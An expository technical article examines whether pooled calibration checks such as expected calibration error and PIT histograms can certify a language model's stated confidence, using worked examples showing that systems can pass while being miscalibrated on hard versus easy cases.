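# Whether Marginal Calibration Checks Can Certify an AI System's Stated Confidence

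## Stated confidence and the checks usually run on it

Stated confidence is what an AI system says about its own uncertainty. A language model may answer a question about a tax rule and add that it is 90% sure, or it may give a range when asked how many people will attend a conference. Such statements are useful because users often cannot tell which of a system's answers are wrong. If the stated confidence is trustworthy, users can act on the answers the system is sure of and check the rest.

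Statisticians call the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies calibration. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist who assigns a 30% probability of pneumonia to each patient in a group. The radiologist is calibrated if 30% of those patients turn out to have pneumonia, and if the same match holds for every other probability the radiologist uses. A system is overconfident if its answers are right less often than its stated confidence implies, and underconfident if they are right more often.

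To test calibration, an evaluator usually pools a batch of graded cases and checks whether stated confidence matches results on average. Any test computed over all cases together, without separating them by kind, is a marginal check. Marginal checks require few resources and have decades of theory behind them. However, a system can pass one while being overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because the two errors cancel in the pool. Whether a pass can still certify a system's confidence depends on what the checks measure and what "certify" should mean.

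### Three forms of stated confidence

The simplest form of stated confidence is a probability that a given answer is right. An evaluator can get this from a language model by asking for it, without access to the model's internals. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes two common ways of asking. The evaluator can request an answer together with a confidence score, or request k different guesses with a probability for each and keep the guess with the highest probability ("top-k" elicitation).

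A model can also state its confidence in a separate turn. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), an audit of small open-weight models, collected the answer first and the confidence in a follow-up call, once as a decimal between 0 and 1 and once as a percentage. Prompt wording can affect how many answers are tested, because answers silently drop out of the calibration test when the confidence reply contains no number that a program can extract. With one paraphrase of the task prompt, only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's confidence replies were usable on a sentiment benchmark. Under most other wordings, the same model met the audit's 80% threshold for usable replies.

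A model's stated confidence can also depend on whose answer it is rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses a prompt that shows a multiple-choice question with an answer filled in and asks for confidence from 0% to 100%. The evaluator then reads the probability the model assigns to each of the 101 possible replies. One version of the prompt presents the answer as the model's own earlier reply, and the other presents it as the user's. The paper finds that models are overconfident in answers presented as their own.

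A related method uses the model's token probabilities instead of its stated confidence. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an evaluator with access to these probabilities can use the probability of the answer as a confidence score. Users do not see this score, and it can differ considerably from the confidence the model states when asked.

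Interest in confidence written as a number dates from about 2022. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) begins its history with Kadavath and colleagues, who had a model check its own answers and used the probability it assigned to the word "True" as its confidence. They also tried scores written out as "30%" or "80%". Also in 2022, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to write its confidence directly.

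In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used prompting instead of fine-tuning. They tested five chat models, including GPT-4, on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions built around common misconceptions. The models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Earlier evidence suggested that this made token probabilities a less reliable guide to correctness. The confidence numbers that the models wrote out often had about half the calibration error of those probabilities. For GPT-3.5 on the trivia questions, the error (on a scale where 0 is perfect) was 0.140 when the researchers measured confidence by how often the model repeated an answer over ten samples. It was 0.068 when they asked for a number, and 0.050 when they asked for two guesses with a number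 each. Having the model write out its reasoning first did not help.

Xiong and colleagues (2024) reported less encouraging results. According to the survey's summary, they found that the stated confidence of models such as GPT-4 was too high, and that no single strategy for prompting and scoring worked across models and datasets. The models in all this work are long out of date, but the ways of asking models for their confidence have changed much less.

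People seldom talk in percentages, and a second form of stated confidence uses words, such as "very likely" or "I am not very sure". These phrases must be converted to numbers before a calibration test can use them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual methods. The evaluator can give each phrase the value that people assign to it, learn a value from a small set of graded answers, or have another language model judge the phrase in context. Tian and colleagues tried the first two. They took one set of values from a social media survey with 123 respondents, and for the other they gave each phrase the share of answers that had been right when the model used it on a separate set of questions.

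Using the survey values tests whether a reader who takes the words in their ordinary sense would be misled. The fitted values set "likely" to whatever accuracy went with it last time, so calibration is built in and the test can only show whether it carries over to new questions. A good score on this second test gives little assurance to a reader who never sees the conversion table.

Some papers make the translation from phrases to probabilities less arbitrary. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its values from a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, which gives average human readings for 35 expressions from "impossible" to "definite". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) puts the table in the prompt and requires the model to choose among ten phrases, each with its own band, so that "Likely" means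 0.6 to 0.7 and "Almost certain" means 0.9 to 1.0. Wang and colleagues object to using single values, because "High confidence" may cover anything from 80% to 100% and two readers may interpret it differently. They represent each phrase by a distribution over probabilities, which they can draw from surveys of how radiologists or the general public understand the words.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 probability words and compared the results with norms that Mosteller and Youtz had assembled from 20 studies of human readers. The models attached higher probabilities to the words than people do, and the gap was widest for "possible". A model could therefore have an accurate estimate of its answer's reliability, choose its usual word for that level, and still mislead the reader. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for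 Large Language Models* also warns that a model's stated confidence may reflect a learned communication style rather than the reliability of its answer.

The third form applies to quantities. An estimate of next year's wheat price will never be exactly right, so a probability of being right is no use, and the system states an interval or a distribution instead. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) elicited confidence intervals on Fermi problems, which ask for order-of-magnitude estimates. *QuantSightBench* (2026) elicited 90% prediction intervals on numerical forecasts, and in its main setting the models searched for information first. Both papers measured empirical coverage, which is how often the true value fell inside the interval, and both found it below the stated level.

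An interval at one confidence level describes little of what a system expects. A full distribution gives a probability for every range of values. Few users want one, but an evaluator can approximate it by asking for several quantiles, such as the values that the quantity has a 5% and a 25% chance of falling below.

### What certifying would mean

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks a language model whether a certain policy covers flood damage. The model answers yes, with 95% confidence, and the office rules let clerks skip the manual check at 95% or above. Whoever certifies the system's stated confidence is telling the clerk that they can skip the check and treat this answer about this policy as having a 1 in 20 chance of error.

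Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) explain in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* that different users lose different amounts from the same forecasting error, so no ranking of two wrong forecasts will satisfy every user. But a forecast that equals the true distribution serves every user at least as well, on average, as any other forecast. A certifier who cannot know what each user stands to lose therefore has good reason to ask whether the stated probabilities are correct, and not just whether they beat a rival's.

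The true distribution cannot be observed, even after the fact, because each forecast has only one outcome. The policy either covers flood damage or does not, and neither result refutes "95%". Evaluators therefore have to work with collections of forecasts and outcomes, and ask what a collection can show about the individual forecasts in it.

The statistician Philip Dawid made this restriction a principle in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). Under his prequential approach (from "predictive" and "sequential"), an assessor judges a forecaster only by the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed, regardless of how it produced the forecasts. The approach suits language models well, since how they arrive at their answers is poorly understood. But a test that follows the principle strictly leaves out the type of policy the clerk asked about, because it is neither a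 forecast nor an outcome. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, note that other researchers do use such features of the case, but decline to do so themselves because it would violate the principle. The standard checks are marginal checks partly because they developed in this tradition.

### Checks on stated probabilities

Suppose a system has answered twenty questions and given a probability for each answer. The table sorts the answers into bins by stated probability.

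| Bin | Stated probabilities | Right | Mean stated | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.52, 0.55, 0.55, 0.58 | 3 of 4 | 0.55 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.72, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.78 | 4 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.82, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.88 | 4 of 5 | 0.85 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.92, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.98 | 5 of 6 | 0.95 | 0.83 | +0.12 |
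| All | | 16 of 20 | 0.795 | 0.80 | −0.005 |

The crudest check is the mean gap, which is the average stated probability minus the share of answers that were right. A positive gap means overconfidence overall, and a negative one means underconfidence. Here the gap is 0.795 − 0.80 = −0.005, which is close to the ideal value of zero. In his lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid puts two question marks beside the requirement that this gap be close to zero, then gives a stricter one, which compares forecasts with outcomes only in cases where the forecast was close to a chosen probability.

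A reliability diagram plots the observed share of correct answers against stated probability for each bin, with stated probability on the horizontal axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The twenty answers give points at (0.55, 0.75), (0.75, 0.80), (0.85, 0.80) and (0.95, 0.83), which form a line much flatter than the diagonal, a pattern the mean gap did not show. The system's answers are right about 80% of the time whether it states 55% or 95% confidence, so its stated confidence carries very little information.

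Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |pₘ − aₘ|

N is the number of answers, nₘ the number in bin m, pₘ their average stated probability and aₘ the share that were right. For the table:

ECE = (4/20)(0.20) + (5/20)(0.05) + (5/20)(0.05) + (6/20)(0.117) = 0.10

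So stated probability misses observed accuracy by ten points on average, in a batch where the mean gap was half a point.

Most papers report ECE, but it is sensitive to chance and to the choice of bins. With only twenty answers, chance alone produces gaps like those in the table. A perfectly calibrated system would get at least three of the four answers in the lowest bin right about 39% of the time, so the largest gap in the table is little evidence of miscalibration. The table uses bins of width 0.1, as Karmakar and Chatterjee do. With two bins, one below 0.5 and one above, all twenty answers would fall in the same bin and ECE would drop to 0.005. Gneiting and Resin avoid choosing bins by hand. Their method fits the closest curve that never falls as stated probability rises, and the fit determines the bins.

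Papers also define ECE differently. Tian and colleagues describe it as an average "(squared)" error, and squaring the gaps would turn the 0.10 above into 0.013. When confidence scores come from token probabilities, researchers must also choose how to normalise the probabilities over the permitted answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice alone moved ECE by an average of 0.149 in their own audit, which is more than the 0.10 in the worked example. Readers comparing two papers' ECE figures should first check that both computed ECE the same way.

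ECE has no sign, so it does not distinguish an overconfident system from an underconfident one, and it does not measure how informative the stated confidence is. Tian and colleagues point out that a system which guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always says 50% has a perfect ECE. The most important limit for certification is that ECE groups answers only by stated confidence. Two answers at 85%, one to a schoolbook question and one to a question that stumps specialists, go into the same bin, and the evaluator sees only their average.

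### Checks on numerical forecasts

A forecast for a quantity is a probability distribution, but the outcome is a single number. The standard way to compare them is the probability integral transform (PIT). If the outcome is y, the PIT is F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to values of y or less. A PIT of 0.5 means the outcome fell on the forecast's median, and a PIT of 0.98 means it fell far out in the upper tail.

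Four invented forecasts show the arithmetic.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Calculation | PIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon temperature | Normal, mean 18 °C, standard deviation 2 | 20 °C | 1 standard deviation above the mean | 0.84 |
| Sale price of a house | Normal, mean 300,000, standard deviation 40,000 | 240,000 | 1.5 standard deviations below the mean | 0.07 |
| Arrival of a train | Uniform, 10 to 30 minutes from now | 14 minutes | (14 − 10) / 20 | 0.20 |
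| Wait for a repair | Exponential, mean 4 hours | 2 hours | 1 − e^(−2/4) | 0.39 |

If a forecast is right, its PIT is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the outcome Y really has the distribution F, and F is continuous and strictly increasing. Then for any u between 0 and 1:

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)), because F is increasing,

and P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u, because Y has distribution F.

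That is the definition of a uniform distribution on 0 to 1. The two lines don't depend on the shape of F, so temperatures, house prices and waiting times all end up on one scale, and an evaluator can put them in one histogram. This convenience explains much of the method's appeal, but it also encourages evaluators to pool quantities that have little in common.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, trace the transform back at least to Pearson in 1933. Its use as a test of forecasts starts with Dawid in 1984. Diebold and colleagues then made it popular, largely by replacing significance tests with plots such as histograms, which help show why uniformity fails. They observed that a formal test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov can reject uniformity but generally gives no guidance as to why.

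Correct forecasts produce a flat histogram, while a slope indicates bias. If every forecast is normal with the right spread but a mean one standard deviation too high, outcomes tend to fall low in the forecast distribution. About 39% of PIT values are then below 0.1 and only about 1% are above 0.9, so the histogram slopes down from left to right. Forecasts that are too low produce the mirror image.

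A U-shaped PIT histogram often means the forecasts are too narrow, which is overconfidence about a quantity. If the stated standard deviation is half the true one, about 26% of PIT values fall in the lowest tenth and another 26% in the highest, instead of 10% in each, and a nominal 90% interval contains the outcome about 59% of the time. A hump in the middle means the forecasts are too wide on average. If the stated standard deviation is twice the true one, each outer tenth holds about 0.5% of the values, and the 90% interval almost always contains the outcome.

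A single histogram can combine these shapes. Diebold and colleagues simulated daily returns on a financial asset with calm and turbulent periods, and forecast a standard normal distribution for every day. The histogram had peaks in the middle and at both ends because such returns include more very small and very large moves than a normal distribution predicts. They used the binomial distribution to draw a confidence band for the height of each bar, to judge whether its unevenness was more than noise. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bars generally adequate.

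Counts and other discrete outcomes break the two-line proof, because F then moves in jumps. Say a forecast for the number of defects in a machine gives 50% to none, 30% to one and 20% to two. F(Y) can only be 0.5, 0.8 or 1, and no correct forecast of this kind could produce a flat histogram. The remedy is to add a random draw. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, give the current definition:

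Z = F(y−) + U × [F(y) − F(y−)]

Here F(y−) is the probability the forecast gives to values strictly below y, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. If one defect turns up, F(y−) is 0.5 and F(y) is 0.8, so a draw of U = 0.4 gives Z = 0.62. Each possible outcome corresponds to an interval between 0 and 1 whose length is its forecast probability. When the forecast is right, outcomes fall in these intervals in proportion to their lengths, and Z is uniform. Two evaluators with different random draws will get slightly different histograms from the same data, so several statisticians have proposed versions without the randomness.

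For forecasts made in sequence, Diebold and colleagues added a second requirement. They proved that if each forecast is the correct distribution given everything that came before, the PIT values are independent of one another as well as uniform. A correct forecast already accounts for all the relevant information in the past, so yesterday's PIT value cannot help predict today's. To check for independence, they plotted the correlation between PIT values one, two, three and more steps apart. They did the same for the squares, cubes and fourth powers of the deviations from the mean, since the size of an error can persist even when its direction does not.

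On simulated returns, using the long-run distribution of returns as the forecast for every day produced an almost perfect histogram. Only the correlations among the squares showed that the forecasts ignored turbulent periods.

The independence test requires forecasts that are ordered in time. It also needs adjusting for forecasts made several steps ahead because, as Gneiting and colleagues note, the PIT values of ideal forecasts made k steps ahead may still depend on each other up to k − 1 steps apart. A benchmark of unrelated estimation questions has no time order, so the evaluator can use only the histogram.

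### What a pass establishes

If the PIT histogram is flat, 90% of the PIT values lie between 0.05 and 0.95, so the outcome fell between the forecast's 5th and 95th percentiles in 90% of the pooled cases. Central intervals at every other level also cover the outcome at their stated rate over the pooled cases. In a 20-bar histogram, the area of the middle 10 bars gives the coverage of the 50% interval, and the area of the middle 18 gives the coverage of the 90% interval. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts by a forecaster who always knew the true distribution, and got coverage of 51.2% and 90.0% for these two intervals.

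An evaluator learns more from the flat histogram than from counting how often a 90% interval contains the outcome. The count checks only one level and doesn't show whether the misses fall evenly above and below the interval. But the histogram still describes only the pool of forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues stress that uniformity is necessary but not sufficient for forecasts to be correct. Forecasters who are systematically wrong can also produce a uniform histogram.

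Auto-calibration is a stricter condition, requiring that outcomes follow the forecast among all cases given that same forecast. For a right-or-wrong outcome, this means the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal, and Resin and colleagues note that a uniform randomised PIT is then equivalent to auto-calibration. For quantities, the two are not equivalent. Checking auto-calibration would take many cases with the identical forecast distribution, which they describe as "very difficult, if not impossible". Evaluators of numerical forecasts therefore use the PIT histogram, which is easy to check but weak. Even auto-calibration, where someone can establish it, pools every kind of case that received the same forecast.

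"Marginal calibration" has a technical sense much narrower than "passes a marginal check". Gneiting and colleagues call a forecaster marginally calibrated if the average of all its forecast distributions equals the overall distribution of outcomes. For weather forecasts, this means that the forecast climate matches the actual climate. To test it, an evaluator averages the cumulative curves of all the forecasts, subtracts the cumulative curve of the outcomes, and checks that the difference stays near zero. This is one of several marginal checks, and it is logically independent of the PIT check, since Gneiting and Resin give examples of forecasts that satisfy either one and fail the other.

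When an answer is simply right or wrong, the narrow condition requires the average stated probability to equal the share of right answers, which is the same as requiring a mean gap of zero. The twenty answers in the table come within half a percentage point of meeting it, even though their reliability curve is nearly flat. Some machine learning papers use "marginal calibration" for another property, which Resin and colleagues call class-wise calibration. It requires a separate reliability diagram for each possible answer category, all on the diagonal. That is a far more demanding test than the mean gap, so a claim of "marginal calibration" is of little use until its author says which of the two it refers to.

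## How a system passes while erring in opposite directions

In Example A, a system answers 1,000 questions and states 80% confidence in every answer. It gets 95% of the 500 easy questions right and 65% of the 500 hard ones. That makes 475 + 325 = 800 correct answers, or 80%, so the mean gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. The reliability diagram has a single point at (0.80, 0.80), on the diagonal, so ECE is also zero.

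The system passes all three checks, but its stated confidence of 80% is wrong for both kinds of question. Someone who trusts that figure expects 100 errors in each set of 500 answers, but gets 175 among the hard answers and 25 among the easy ones. They therefore spend time checking easy answers that hardly need it. The system is 15 points overconfident on hard questions and 15 points underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

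If easy and hard questions arrive at random in equal numbers, the record of stated probabilities and outcomes looks just like that of a system whose every answer has a true 80% chance of being right. An evaluator who strictly follows Dawid's prequential principle looks only at forecasts and outcomes, and so cannot tell the two systems apart, however many answers the test includes.

In Example B, the system's confidence does vary with difficulty. It states 70% on the 500 hard questions and gets 60% of them right, and it states 90% on the 500 easy ones and gets them all right. The average stated probability is 80% and 800 of the 1,000 answers are right, so the mean gap is again zero. But the reliability diagram now has two points, (0.70, 0.60) and (0.90, 1.00), and neither is on the diagonal. ECE is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.10.

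| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 80% stated, 65% right | 70% stated, 60% right |
| Easy questions | 80% stated, 95% right | 90% stated, 100% right |
| Mean gap | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability diagram | On the diagonal | Off the diagonal at both points |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |

The mean gap misses both cancellations because it adds up errors over the whole batch. The reliability diagram and ECE add up errors only among answers with similar stated probabilities, so they miss Example A but catch Example B, provided 70% and 90% fall in separate bins.

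Example B is also easier to repair than Example A. A user could correct Example B's numbers for both kinds of question by reading 70% as 60% and 90% as 100%. No such conversion works for Example A, because the same 80% would have to become 65% for some answers and 95% for others. Researchers use the term "grouping loss" for the error that remains in a calibrated score when answers with different chances of being right share the same score.

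### Why yes-or-no outcomes have only one blind spot

Auto-calibration, which requires outcomes to follow the forecast among all cases given that same forecast, draws the line between the two examples. With F for the forecast distribution and Y for the outcome, the condition is

P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every value y.

Example A meets it, because 80% of the answers stated at 80% are right, and Example B does not.

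Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, proved that forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes are auto-calibrated if and only if their randomised PIT is uniform. They call the result surprising, since a PIT histogram pools all the forecasts, while auto-calibration must hold for each one separately.

It is easy to see why the result holds when a system uses a limited set of probabilities. Code a wrong answer as 0 and a right answer as 1. If the system states probability p, with p strictly between 0 and 1, then a wrong answer gets a random PIT value between 0 and 1 − p, and a right answer gets one between 1 − p and 1. Let q be the share of these answers that are right. The density of their PIT values is (1 − q)/(1 − p) below the point 1 − p and q/p above it, so it has a step at 1 − p of height

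q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

The step disappears only if q = p. Answers with different stated probabilities have steps at different points, so the steps cannot cancel, and the pooled histogram is flat only if every step is zero. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that this holds for any distribution of stated probabilities.

In Example A, the pooled density is 1 everywhere. In Example B, it is 0.67 below 0.1, 1.22 between 0.1 and 0.3, and 0.98 above 0.3, so the PIT check catches Example B, as ECE does.

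For yes-or-no outcomes, then, an evaluator with enough data can rule out every source of error except differences between cases that received the same stated probability. That exception is large, and numerical forecasts have a second one.

The equivalence fails once there are three possible outcomes. Gneiting and Ranjan give an example with outcomes 0, 1 and 2, in which a forecaster issues two forecasts equally often.

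| Forecast for 0, 1, 2 | True probabilities | PIT density below 0.5 | PIT density above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 75%, 25%, 0% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 25%, 37.5%, 37.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Both forecasts put 50% on the lowest outcome, so both have a step at 0.5. One step goes down and the other goes up by the same amount, so the pooled histogram is flat. Because the forecasts differ, a test of auto-calibration would evaluate them separately and show that both are wrong.

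A forecaster can have uniform PIT values and also pass a check of marginal calibration in the narrow sense, where the average forecast must match the overall distribution of outcomes, without being auto-calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan conjectured this, and Gneiting and Resin proved it with a counterexample. Their forecaster gives 50% to one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the others, and favours each outcome a third of the time. When it favours the middle outcome, that outcome occurs 80% of the time instead of 50%. When it favours the lowest, the lowest occurs 50% of the time, as forecast, but the middle and highest occur 10% and 40% of the time instead of 25% each. The pattern when it favours the highest is the mirror image. Each outcome still occurs in a third of all cases, matching the average forecast, and the PIT values are exactly uniform.

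Resin and colleagues give a three-outcome forecast that also passes several stronger checks, including some that condition on the forecast's own quantiles, but is still not auto-calibrated. When a system forecasts quantities, adding more checks of this type therefore rules out more miscalibrated forecasts, but not all of them.

### Four forecasters with flat histograms

The best-known demonstration for numerical forecasts is a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues. On each of 10,000 occasions, they drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. In weather terms, μ represents the state of the atmosphere this morning, which a good meteorologist could observe. Four forecasters predicted each outcome. The interval widths in the table follow from the forecasters' formulas.

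| Forecaster | Forecast | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Normal, mean μ, variance 1 | 3.3 |
| Climatological | Normal, mean 0, variance 2, on every occasion | 4.7 |
| Unfocused | Equal mixture of two normals with variance 1, one centred on μ and the other on μ + 1 or μ − 1, chosen by a coin toss | 3.7 |
| Hamill's | One of three at random: mean μ + ½, variance 1; mean μ − ½, variance 1; mean μ, variance 1.69 | 3.3, 3.3 or 4.3 |

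Only the ideal forecaster is right, yet all four forecasters' PIT histograms look flat. Gneiting and colleagues call this "a disconcerting result" given how heavily forecasters rely on these histograms.

The climatological forecaster ignores the morning's weather and issues the long-run distribution every day. Its 90% interval runs from −2.33 to 2.33. On an average day, when μ = 0, that interval covers the outcome 98% of the time. When μ is 2 or −2, coverage drops to 63%. As in Example A, the forecaster states the same confidence in every case, and that confidence is correct only as an average over all cases.

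The unfocused forecaster does respond to the weather, but adds an error of its own. Its PIT values are exactly uniform, and the proof is short. Measure everything from μ, so that the outcome is standard normal. If the coin adds 1, the forecast is an equal mixture of normals centred on 0 and 1, and if the coin subtracts 1, the centres are −1 and 0. The lower mixture is simply the upper mixture shifted down by 1. Pick any u between 0 and 1, and let a be the value below which the upper mixture puts probability u. With Φ for the cumulative standard normal distribution, this means

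½ [Φ(a) + Φ(a − 1)] = u.

The lower mixture puts the same probability u below a − 1. So the PIT is at most u if the outcome is below a when the coin adds 1, or below a − 1 when the coin subtracts 1. Each result of the toss has probability ½, which gives

P(PIT ≤ u) = ½ Φ(a) + ½ Φ(a − 1) = u.

This is again the uniform distribution, although no single forecast was correct. The forecast's median is half a unit too high when the coin adds 1, so 69% of outcomes fall below it, and half a unit too low when the coin subtracts 1, so only 31% do.

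In an example Hamill published in 2001, a master forecaster assigns each day's forecast to one of three students. One student always forecasts too high, one always too low, and one always states too wide a range. Their 90% intervals cover the outcome 86%, 86% and 97% of the time, or 89.4% on average. The PIT values are not exactly uniform here, but Gneiting and colleagues show that their cumulative distribution never departs from the diagonal by more than 0.0032.

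It takes an enormous test to detect a departure that small. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks at the largest distance between the observed cumulative distribution of the PIT values and the diagonal. With n cases, it rejects uniformity at the 5% level when that distance exceeds about 1.36/√n. For 10,000 cases the threshold is 0.0136, more than four times the true departure. For the threshold to come down to 0.0032, the evaluator needs

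n = (1.36 / 0.0032)² = 425² ≈ 180,000 cases.

If the evaluator knows which student made each forecast, the largest departure for either of the biased students is 2Φ(0.25) − 1 = 0.197, and the same formula gives about 50 cases. For the student with the wide ranges, the departure is 0.063, and about 460 cases are enough. Pooling the three students requires thousands of times as many cases as testing one of the biased students alone.

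A check of marginal calibration in the narrow sense would detect two of these forecasters. The outcomes have an overall variance of 2, while the average forecast has a variance of 2.5 for the unfocused forecaster and 2.4 for Hamill's. The climatological forecaster still passes that check. It would even pass a test of auto-calibration, because it always gives the same forecast, which is the true distribution of the outcomes.

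### Forecasts that are right about part of the input

Example C simplifies the climatological forecaster so that cases differ only in difficulty. Half of the cases are easy, with normally distributed outcomes that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other half are hard, with normally distributed outcomes that have mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The system cannot or does not distinguish them, and always states the equal mixture of the two distributions.

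The pooled outcomes follow that mixture exactly, so the PIT values are uniform. The central 90% interval runs from about −3.85 to 3.85, because ½ [Φ(3.85) + Φ(3.85/3)] = 0.95. It covers more than 99.9% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, so nearly all the misses are hard cases. The 50% interval, about −1.08 to 1.08, is further off for both groups, covering 72% of easy cases and 28% of hard ones.

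Separate histograms would show the problem, with a hump for the easy cases and a U shape for the hard ones, but the combined histogram is flat.

Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*, prove a theorem that covers Example C and a great many others. Let x be everything known about a case, and let g(x) be any summary of it. Suppose the system's forecast is the correct distribution of the outcome given the summary alone:

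f̂(y | x) = f(y | g(x)).

All cases that share one value of the summary receive the same forecast, and that forecast is the true distribution of their outcomes, so their PIT values are uniform. Pooling these uniform sets gives a uniform set, so the system's PIT values are uniform overall.

In Example C the summary is empty because the system uses nothing about the case, but more realistic summaries keep some information. Zhao and colleagues mention linear models, which reduce all the inputs to a single weighted sum, and models that select some inputs and drop the rest. A language model might state wider ranges for prices than for dates, and get both right on average, but not state wider ranges for obscure items than for familiar ones. It would pass, and Zhao and colleagues note that models like this can pass "regardless of the sample size".

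Gneiting and Ranjan had proved essentially the same fact a decade earlier. They call a forecast ideal relative to a body of information if it is the correct distribution given that information, and every such forecast satisfies both the PIT check and marginal calibration. They take this as support for the PIT check, because it does not fail a forecaster for lacking information. Zhao and colleagues consider it a defect that a model can pass without using information it was given.

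Both readings are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. If nobody could have told the hard cases from the easy ones, 80% is the best number available in Example A. Users of AI systems are rarely in that position. The insurance clerk can see that a policy is unusual and wants to know whether 95% means the same for it as for a standard policy. The clerk cannot learn this from a pass, because the theorem guarantees a pass to systems whose 95% means different things for the two kinds of policy.

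Astronomers have seen this happen with estimates of galaxy redshift. A galaxy's redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light, and so indicates its distance. Measuring redshift properly requires a spectrum, which is too slow for billions of galaxies, so surveys estimate it from brightness in a few colour filters. In *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches for The Rubin Observatory*, Schmidt, Malz and colleagues (2020) compared twelve programs that produce a full probability distribution for each galaxy's redshift, using 44,404 simulated galaxies for training and 399,356 for testing.

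One of the twelve programs, trainZ, deliberately ignores the brightness measurements and gives every galaxy the same forecast, the distribution of redshifts in the training set. It beat all eleven serious programs on the measures based on PIT values. Ideally, 0.02% of PIT values fall within 0.0001 of either end of the scale, and trainZ matched that figure exactly, while several of the serious programs had rates above 2%. Schmidt and colleagues call this "alarming" because astronomers had been comparing programs on these same measures.

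A different measure put trainZ last. The conditional density estimation loss is the average squared distance between the forecast density and the true one. The true density is unknown, but expanding the square leaves two terms that an evaluator can estimate, plus a constant K that is the same for every program:

loss = E[∫ f̂(z | x)² dz] − 2 E[f̂(Z | x)] + K.

The second term rewards a program for putting high density on each galaxy's actual redshift, so a program that cannot tell one galaxy from another scores badly. With K left out, trainZ scored −0.83, and the best program, FlexZBoost, scored −10.60 (lower is better). Anyone choosing by PIT histogram would have preferred trainZ to CMNN, whose histogram showed that its distributions were too wide, but CMNN came second with −10.43.

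Because K is unknown, the loss ranks the programs without showing how far the best one is from the truth. It can therefore be used to detect trainZ's failure but not to certify FlexZBoost. The conditions also unusually favoured trainZ because the training and test galaxies came from the same population. If the test set had contained a different mix of galaxies, trainZ's single distribution would no longer have matched the set as a whole.

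### Recalibrating on the pool

A developer whose system fails a marginal check can often fix the failure without retraining the system. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, describe a simple way to do it for numerical forecasts:

1. Collect cases that the system did not train on, and compute the PIT value of each.
2. For every level p, find the share of PIT values at or below p, and fit a rising curve R to these shares.
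3. Replace every future forecast F(y) with R(F(y)).

If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the system's 95% quantile, for instance, the procedure relabels that quantile as the 80% quantile. With enough data, the new PIT values are uniform by construction. In tests with a neural network on eight standard datasets, the procedure reduced the calibration error on separate test cases every time, in one dataset from 0.205 to 0.017. That error measures pooled coverage, which is also what the procedure adjusts.

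R depends only on p, so it makes the same correction to every forecast, whether the case is hard or easy. Suppose a system always states a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 for the outcomes in Example C. It is exactly right about easy cases and much too confident about hard ones. Its 90% interval covers 90% of easy cases, 42% of hard cases and 66% of the pool, so it fails. Recalibration then replaces its one forecast with the overall distribution of outcomes, which is the mixture in Example C. Coverage rises to 90% in the pool and 80% on hard cases, which helps users with hard cases, but the intervals for easy cases become more than twice as wide as they should be. The recalibrated system has a perfect PIT histogram even though it is wrong about both kinds of case.

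Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast that ignores the inputs counts as calibrated under their definition. They therefore also ask for sharpness, meaning narrow forecasts, and measure it by the average variance of the forecast distributions. In Example C, a forecaster who states the correct distribution for each case has a variance of 1 on easy cases and 9 on hard ones, which averages 5. A forecaster who states the mixture every time also averages 5, so the two score the same on both calibration and sharpness.

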